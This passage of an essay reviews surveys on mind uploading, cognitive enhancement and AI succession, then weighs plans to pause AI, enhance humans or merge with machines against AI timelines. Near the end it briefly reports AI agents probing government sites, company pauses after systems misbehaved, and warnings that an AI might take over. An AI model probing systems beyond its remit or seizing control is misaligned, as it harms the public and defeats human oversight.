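PhilPapers gave the question to a random sixth of the participants and let others choose to answer it. Including these volunteers made little difference to the results for uploading, but a lot to those for "Immortality (would you choose it?)". Counting those who skipped the question, 43 per cent of all participants said yes and 40 per cent said no, while among those picked at random, 37 per cent said yes and 44 per cent said no. Philosophers who volunteer to answer a question about immortality are apparently more likely to want it than their colleagues,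 which a smaller or less careful survey could easily have missed.

Philosophers' answers about survival seem fairly stable. In the departments that PhilPapers could compare with its 2009 survey, 36 per cent chose survival in the teletransporter case both times, while the share choosing death rose from 31 to 34 per cent. The order in which philosophers saw the personal identity and teletransporter questions made no significant difference to their answers. By contrast, the share who would divert a runaway trolley to save five people differed by about 12 percentage points depending on whether they had first considered pushing a man off a footbridge. But stable answers can still be wrong, and people who have defended a theory in print have a reason to stick to it.

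### Neuroscientists on memory and emulation

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 (*What are memories made of?*, 2025). Thirty-three were experts on how the brain stores memories, and the rest had presented work at a conference on computational neuroscience. Seventy per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, rather than of molecular details.

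They were less sure that anyone could read a memory from a brain's structure. Given a complete snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, 46 per cent agreed that someone could in principle extract at least one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, and 32 per cent disagreed. A majority also thought that this would require knowing the types and locations of individual biomolecules, at least in some cases. Existing brain maps contain hardly any of this information.

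Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues then asked the neuroscientists to imagine a brain that had been fixed with chemicals and stored at a very low temperature, with ideal results. The neuroscientists estimated the chance that it would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Their median estimate was 41 per cent, but they disagreed widely, with answers clustering around 10 and 75 per cent.

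The median estimate of the chance of a successful emulation was 40 per cent if researchers had a structural map of one animal's brain and recordings only from other members of its species. It rose to 62 per cent if they had also recorded the activity of that animal's own brain cells. This would favour a living volunteer over someone whose brain had been in storage for decades, because scientists could record the volunteer's brain activity before scanning the brain.

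The neuroscientists also gave dates by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that someone would have emulated a member of each species.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are medians, and the later ones are very rough because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. The question also didn't specify how much AI might speed up the research. If the estimate for humans is about right, uploading will come too late to help anyone keep pace with AI this century, unless AI progress slows dramatically.

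Only 12 per cent of the memory experts and 7 per cent of the conference group responded. Kendziorra also works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes the preservation of people after death, so he has an interest in the result. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many uploading enthusiasts responded. Some respondents described their own answers as "wild speculation". Even someone fully confident in an emulation could still doubt that it was conscious or was the original person.

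### The public on implants, genes and embryos

In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Fifty-six per cent thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13 per cent thought it would be a good idea, and the rest were unsure. Only 20 per cent would want such an implant themselves. But more than three-quarters favoured allowing implants that helped paralysed people to move, and about two-thirds favoured them for treating mental decline in old age.

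In Pew's earlier survey, in 2016, about a third wanted an implant that would improve their concentration and thinking. The questions differed, so the two results don't clearly show that demand fell. Pew doesn't appear to have repeated the 2021 question since Neuralink first implanted a device in a patient in January 2024. Nor did it ask people whether they would change their minds if their colleagues had implants or AI threatened their jobs, the situation advocates of merger have in mind.

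People also distinguish between genetic treatment and genetic enhancement. In 2018 Pew asked 2,537 Americans about changing a baby's genetic characteristics. Seventy-two per cent thought this appropriate for treating a serious disease that the baby would have at birth, but only 19 per cent thought it appropriate for making the baby more intelligent. In a later Pew survey of 20 countries and territories, a median of 14 per cent thought it appropriate for increasing intelligence, but in India 64 per cent did. Results from the United States are therefore a poor guide to which countries might adopt genetic enhancement first.

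Embryo screening seems more acceptable than gene editing. Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked more than 6,800 Americans to imagine they were already having IVF and could use a free, safe service to raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 to 5 per cent. Thirty-eight per cent were more likely than not to use embryo screening, compared with 28 per cent for gene editing and 68 per cent for a course to prepare for the entrance test. Respondents were somewhat more willing to use a service when told that most people in their position used it.

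That last result suggests how a society could adopt something most of its members dislike. A mother may think embryo selection is bad for society and still pay for it if she believes the parents of her daughter's future classmates will use it too. People can therefore answer very differently when asked what is good for society and when asked what they would do themselves, and both questions are legitimate.

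Opinion on embryo screening may also be easy to change. Furrer and colleagues (2024) found that large majorities of Americans approved of screening for disease, while only about a third approved of screening for behavioural or physical traits. But in a small additional sample, people who saw a list of possible concerns at the start of the survey were less likely to approve, and more likely to be unsure, than those who saw it at the end.

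*Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* found that younger people and science fiction fans were more accepting of cognitive enhancement. Enhancement may become more popular if the young keep their views as they age, but they may be interested mainly because they are taking exams and starting careers.

### Who condemns uploading

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues studied who objects to uploading. They used a story based on Moravec's surgery, in which a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that do the surgeon's work and then wakes up inside a computer. Participants judged whether the scientist had acted morally.

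Across four studies with 952 people, those who valued purity highly or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned the scientist more for uploading a mind. People familiar with science fiction approved more. It made no important difference whether the mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, or whether the scientist's body died. People who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, which suggests that they did not see it as suicide.

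But in the story the scientist wakes up, so the answers show only whether people approve of uploading when it works. They don't show whether people believe it would work. A version that ended with "a program with his memories started running" might produce much more disapproval, especially from people who condemn suicide. Science fiction may also lead people to assume that uploading works, because characters in films and novels usually survive it.

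*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), a later study of 1,007 people, compared approval of the scientist with beliefs about life after death. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who thought consciousness ends with the body gave the scientist 4.6 on average, those who were unsure 4.2, and those who believed in an afterlife 3.9. All three averages are close to the midpoint of 4, so even the believers were on the whole undecided rather than hostile.

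People who felt that their lives mattered in the wider universe were also less approving of uploading, whatever they believed about death. They may already expect to leave something behind and so have less need of a technological afterlife. The relationship was weak, explaining less than 4 per cent of the variation in approval. Laakasuo and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and about two-thirds of their participants were atheists or agnostics, a much larger share than in the American public. In the earlier research, religious Americans were less approving of uploading than other Americans, but religion made no such difference in Finland.

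### Sentient machines and the end of humanity

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports the 2021 and 2023 results of the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a representative survey of American adults about minds that might exist in machines. In 2023, one in five respondents believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. The survey also found that 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI and 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Support for banning sentience-related technologies had grown since 2021.

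Wanting rights for sentient machines is consistent with wanting a ban on making them, just as someone may oppose breeding a kind of dog whose shape makes it suffer and still want the law to protect the dogs that exist. This combination of views is evidence against the hope that sympathy for machines will lead people to welcome machine successors. The level of support for a ban is less certain than the trend, because people tend to agree with survey statements, and agreeing has no consequences for them.

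In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) examined how bad people think human extinction would be. They asked members of the British and American public to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

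Someone who counts only the people alive today should choose the first difference, because in a world of eight billion people it amounts to 6.4 billion deaths, while going from 80 to 100 per cent adds 1.6 billion more. Only about a quarter of the Americans given the basic version chose the second difference, as someone who cares about all the generations that would never exist should. The proportion was higher, though still less than half, when the catastrophe left people alive but unable to have children, which suggests that the immediate deaths in the basic version had distracted people from the future.

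Answers changed most when the researchers described humanity surviving and living for a very long time without war, crime or sadness. About three-quarters of people then thought extinction uniquely bad. People's views on extinction therefore depend heavily on how good they expect the future to be, as many philosophers think they should.

These experiments don't show what people think of replacement, because no successor takes humanity's place in them. The researchers could add a fourth outcome, in which humans die out and conscious AIs enjoy the same wonderful future. People who thought this nearly as good as human survival would be siding with Shiller, while those who thought it nearly as bad as an empty world would be closer to Williams and Cohen. No published poll appears to have asked this or any similar question about AI succeeding humanity.

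The most relevant recent polls are about whether companies should build superhuman AI. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on AI, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. But someone who wanted that proof first could still be happy for an AI that met the standard to take over from humans.

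There also appears to be no sound survey of how many AI researchers accept replacement, so any percentage is a guess, usually based on conversations at conferences. Large surveys have asked researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but a researcher who answers 5 per cent might dread or welcome it. A useful survey would sample researchers at random, let them answer anonymously, and ask separately about the issues that successionists distinguish, such as whether the machines are conscious and whether humans agreed to be replaced.

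Such a survey could show governments how far to trust developers who promise to keep humans in control. If the share of philosophers who call uploading death rose from 54 to 90 per cent, courts might also begin to treat it as killing, and fewer people would volunteer. But nobody surveyed has met an upload, and philosophers' opinions would not change a patient's chances of surviving the procedure.

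## Proposals to enhance first, merge or hand over, and their timetables

People who want to avoid replacement by AI disagree about what should happen first. Some would halt AI development until humans have become smarter, others would join humans to AI, and others would keep AI limited enough to remain a tool. A more optimistic plan is to build superintelligence safely and have it enhance humans. Each plan depends on events happening in a particular order, so delay alone can make it fail.

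In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared five routes to greater-than-human intelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He thought biological enhancement could produce at least a weak form of superintelligence, but that machines could eventually become much more intelligent. He doubted that implants would produce superintelligence at all. He also thought progress on one route could speed up another. Enhanced scientists would find it easier to build AI, and engineers might learn how to make brain-like machines from a half-finished brain emulation.

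### Halting AI until people are smarter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an immediate halt to work on superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence would otherwise kill everyone. They think alignment, the problem of giving an AI aims that are safe for humans, is solvable but beyond today's researchers.

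*Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares these researchers to alchemists, who often believed they had found a way to make gold. An alchemist who was wrong could try again, but the supplement predicts that the first misaligned superintelligence will leave no survivors. People somewhat smarter than Einstein might be better at noticing when they are fooling themselves.

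Many AI researchers hope that AI will solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem too hard for the best humans would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Enhanced humans would have ordinary human brains and emotions, so other people could understand them much better than they could understand an AI.

*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* argues that enhancement wouldn't let anyone keep pace with AI. It compares augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race the Model T. The comparison illustrates this view but doesn't prove it, because it assumes that machines will improve faster than bodies. The small gains from drugs and implants so far are better evidence for the view.

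Their proposal therefore works only if the halt comes first and stays in place. Enhanced researchers would still need years or decades to solve alignment, and Yudkowsky and Soares say this is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they add that smarter people could help even if they never solved alignment, perhaps by negotiating better treaties or by advancing medicine so quickly that fewer people saw a need for superhuman AI.

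### How long enhancement would take

In 2024, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as tsvibt and works on accelerating human enhancement, compared the possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. Benson-Tilsen aims to create many people with an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above average, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance.

| Method | Main obstacles, according to Benson-Tilsen |
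|---|---|
| Emulate a brain, then improve the software | Nobody understands the slower processes in neurons, and partial success could speed up dangerous AI |
| Edit genes in an adult's brain | Editing tools are hard to deliver and damage DNA, and the gain might not exceed 30 to 45 IQ points |
| Link brain areas, or two people's brains, with electrodes | Linking areas within a brain may take over a million connections, and implants provide fewer than 10,000 |
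| Transplant extra neurons | The surgery is risky, and nobody can grow high-quality neurons |
| Make babies from cells with many favourable genetic variants | Biologists can't yet prepare such cells for healthy development, and the babies have to grow up |

He expects only the last method to work, although he admits that he made up the numbers in his summary table. He calculates that selection using existing genetic scores could add 50 IQ points. That would take a child of average parents to 150, far short of 205. Even that gain may be too optimistic, because the scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers.

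If a clinic selects an embryo early in 2027, the child will be a 25-year-old researcher in 2052. But the screening available now might add only two or three IQ points, so strong enhancement has to wait for better methods.

In January 2026, in the comments on his essay *HIA and X-risk part 2*, about the dangers of human intelligence amplification (HIA), Benson-Tilsen guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 to 10 years. The first enhanced researchers would then turn 25 between about 2056 and 2061. Prodigies might start work at 18, but that would bring these dates forward by only seven years. One commenter guessed that strong enhancement would take around 50 years, because scientists would want to see a lightly modified generation grow up healthy before they made larger changes to the next.

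A method that worked on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026) on whether AI will arrive too soon for genetic enhancement to help predicts that adult methods will probably take decades to develop. Geneticists can learn from the billions of people already alive, but nobody has comparable data on treatments that make adults cleverer. Each experiment might take months or years, and animal tests can't show whether a treatment improves human reasoning. Benson-Tilsen would probably join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed.

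His reasons do more to show that adult enhancement is uncertain than that it must be slow. Someone might discover an effective treatment for adults next year, but no discovery is likely to turn a newborn into a researcher within five years.

### How soon AI might overtake people

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can do. It records how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024.

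Other estimates are slower. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks AI completes 80 per cent of the time doubles every 4.2 months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its time horizon, measured by how long tasks take people, at no less than 16 hours. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so seven more doublings would bring the time horizon to a year of work. At the current rate of one doubling every four months, that would happen in 2028. If each doubling took two years, it would happen in 2040. For it to happen in 2052, each doubling would have to take about three years and nine months, eleven times as long as now.

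This calculation extends a trend far beyond the data. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and an AI that completed half of a set of year-long software projects might still be bad at running a company or judging a new idea. But the trend could slow a lot and still reach year-long projects before the child from the 2027 embryo finished school.

AI has also begun to do some of the research that improves AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate.

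In a less favourable outside test, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Forecasts differ by decades. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (May 2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

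The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) found much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. Even this slow forecast leaves a substantial chance that AGI will arrive before the 2027 embryo becomes a researcher.

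Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he doubts that anyone should be confident it will. He argues that current AIs gained most of their abilities by copying what humans had already worked out, and that they still need far more examples than a person does to learn something new.

He also argues that faster enhancement is worth pursuing even if it will probably come too late. Suppose AGI would be fatal, and enhanced people could prevent the disaster once they were ready. Getting them ready in 40 years instead of 50 would help if AGI would otherwise have arrived during the decade in between. The table extends his calculation to other rates.

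| Yearly chance of AGI | No AGI after 25 years | No AGI after 40 years | No AGI after 50 years | Gain from being ready in 40 years, not 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60.3% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 27.7% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

In a world of eight billion, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. But if the yearly chance of AGI is 20 per cent, the benefit almost vanishes. The calculation also assumes that enhanced people would be certain to prevent the disaster. If they had only a 10 per cent chance of doing so, every gain in the last column would shrink to a tenth. Supporters of enhancement may therefore do the most good by lowering the yearly chance of AGI. Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026) agrees that a pause is the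 top priority, but argues that people will eventually need a way out of it.

### Merging with AI

In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman argued for merger on the grounds that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He preferred a single team whose members all care about one another, and called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". Without one, he thought, people might serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer, and then fade away. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merger between 2025 and 2075.

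Altman used "merge" broadly, to mean either electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun with phones and social media. In this sense a merger needs no new technology, but it gives little protection against conflict between humans and machines. A woman may be very fond of a chatbot whose maker wants her attention and money, so their friendship doesn't give them the same aims. A merger would have to do that to prevent conflict, and faster electrodes wouldn't be enough by themselves.

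His later statements are milder. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reports that he wrote in June 2025 that "the merge happens slowly". The Nation (2026) reports that he said on 1 May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation article contrasts this with his 2017 essay, but wanting such tools now is consistent with wanting a merger later.

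Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reached a similar conclusion because he feared concentrated power. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) replied to Marc Andreessen's manifesto, and Fortune (2023) noted that the essay was more cautious about AI than the manifesto. Buterin proposed "d/acc", which *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) expands as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves more than those that help them cause harm.

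Buterin argued that only a very powerful world government could stop every small group from building superintelligence. If people don't want such a government, he argued, someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than humans, and humans using tools with their hands won't be able to resist it. So he wanted people to cooperate much more closely with computers, first through brain-computer interfaces, then through biological improvements and perhaps eventually by uploading.

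The argument gives a good reason to want a merger but not to expect one in time. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an implant that delivered skills or understanding would have to write in the brain's format, which scientists are far from decoding. If scientists began to decode it, AI developers might use the half-finished discovery first. A person who could control ten computers by thought would still be no match for an AI that controlled a million.

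Buterin has also suggested a "soft pause" to gain time. As ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) describes it, controls built into hardware would cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. That might be long enough to fix a dangerous system but not to develop an implant that people could think with. If the computing power used for AI grew fourfold a year, a 99 per cent cut would undo a little over three years of growth.

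In February 2026, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, Buterin warned that the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" would rise as AI became more powerful. The order of events is therefore especially important to him. If superintelligence arrived before the implants, people would have to ask it, or its owners, for permission to merge.

### Keeping AI a tool, or building on it

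Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants to avoid the race. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines the dangerous kind of AI as one that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes can be extremely intelligent without being general or autonomous. Aguirre would let companies build such powerful tools but prevent them from combining all three properties, partly by limiting the computing power they may use.

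His plan doesn't depend on enhancement, so people could adopt it at once, but its limits would have to become stricter over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a developer would need only about a thousandth of the original amount after ten years, and a limit that was safe in 2027 would be far too generous in 2037.

The institute organised a shorter *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The statement sets no end date, so the ban could last a few years or several centuries.

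Others would rather build superintelligence and enhance people afterwards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, expects that rapid AI-driven progress could bring much longer healthy lives and great abundance. It also warns that an AI, or whoever controlled it, might take over.

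Under this plan, nobody has to wait for a generation to grow up before using AI. But today's researchers, perhaps with help from AI, would have to solve alignment first, and Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement because they doubt that those researchers can. If they are right, AI would not be safe enough to deliver the enhancement. If researchers do solve alignment, enhancement could be one of the benefits, and there would be no need to rush it.

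| Plan | What has to come before superintelligence | How long superintelligence would have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Enhance embryos | A strong genetic method, a grown-up generation and its research | At least 30 years |
| Enhance adults | A method nobody has yet found, and the enhanced adults' research | Unknown, probably decades |
| Merge | Implants that improve healthy people's thinking and keep the human part useful | Unknown |
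| Keep AI a tool | Limits that every major developer obeys | As long as it remains unsafe |
| Build it, then enhance | A solution to alignment from today's people | Until they find one |
| Hand over | Strong evidence that the AIs deserve trust, and that they are conscious if their experiences are to replace ours | Until the evidence exists |

### What the pauses of 2026 show

AI companies paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards,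 according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

These pauses show that companies with a lot of money at stake will sometimes stop when their own systems misbehave, but not that all the companies would stop together or that a government could make them. The child from the 2027 embryo would need a pause about 650 times as long as the two-week one. The companies also stopped to fix particular problems and carry on, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want them to stop developing frontier AI altogether.

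Clark reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 AI company employees, including senior people from the major Western companies, signed a statement asking the United States to help them pace AI progress. Pacing could mean much less than a halt, but it would be a step towards the coordination that a longer pause needs.

A long pause would also be harder to enforce than a short one. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes research that needs huge data centres from more theoretical work that people can do on ordinary computers. Inspectors can find a data centre by its chips and electricity use, but they can't easily detect theoretical work. After 25 years, theoretical advances might make it possible to build dangerous AI with much less hardware, which would make the ban harder to enforce at about the time the enhanced researchers were starting work.

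### Whether smarter people would make AI safer

Bostrom recognised in *Superintelligence* that smarter people would probably speed up work on both AI and ways to control it. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away at the present pace, and a solution to alignment is 30. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, the AI would arrive in 10 years and the solution in 15, still too late. If enhancement quadrupled the speed of alignment research but only doubled that of AI development, the solution would arrive in seven and a half years, before the AI.

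Bostrom thought greater intelligence might help people more with controlling AI than with building it. AI developers can learn from trial and error, while people have to work out how to control a superintelligence before they have one to experiment on, which takes foresight. Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to expect the opposite. Developers can run many experiments at once and combine the results, but alignment researchers often have to understand one difficulty before they can see the next. Alignment may also depend more than AI development does on patience and humility, which IQ tests don't measure.

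These arguments may apply to different degrees of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment would gain most from a few extraordinarily intelligent people, while ordinary AI development could also use many people who were only somewhat smarter. If so, modest enhancement, the only kind likely to be available soon, could do more harm than strong enhancement. A halt on AI would reduce this danger only to the extent that it also covered theoretical research.

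Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, defends enhancement with Bostrom's "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make AI safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best, so more intelligence would probably help.

A good reply in his essay on the dangers is that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction could disrupt them. If the present level is best, that may therefore not be a coincidence. Enhancement that spread slowly would give institutions more time to adapt, but it would also need a longer halt.

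Benson-Tilsen also hopes that more intelligent AI developers would see the danger for themselves and stop. He thinks the rest would find it harder to continue if large numbers of obviously cleverer people told them not to. One commenter was sceptical because millions of people already have an IQ above 145, and almost none are trying to reduce the risk from AI. This is only an informal observation, but it suggests that intelligence alone doesn't make people care about a problem or agree on what to do about it.

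Enhanced people might also have bad values. Benson-Tilsen compares them to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the enhanced would keep human emotions. They add that the project could choose people who were already visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly and have them work in a well-designed institution.

It can choose adults in this way but not embryos, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be kind or to want to do alignment research. The safeguard therefore fits adult enhancement, for which no one has a method, much better than the genetic route that Benson-Tilsen expects to work. He assumes that anyone could use the technology, because restricting it would be unjust and cause conflict. Instead of relying on choosing good people, he hopes that some of the many people it produced would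 be wise as well as brilliant.

Wide access would also make it harder for a small group to use its greater intelligence to dominate everyone else. But Benson-Tilsen estimates that one strong genetic method would cost very roughly $100,000 per child. At that price, enhancing a million children a year would cost $100 billion, so rich families and countries would probably go first. He expects the price to fall eventually, but even if it fell to almost nothing within ten years, the first enhanced children would be ten years older than the rest and would reach universities, companies and governments before them.
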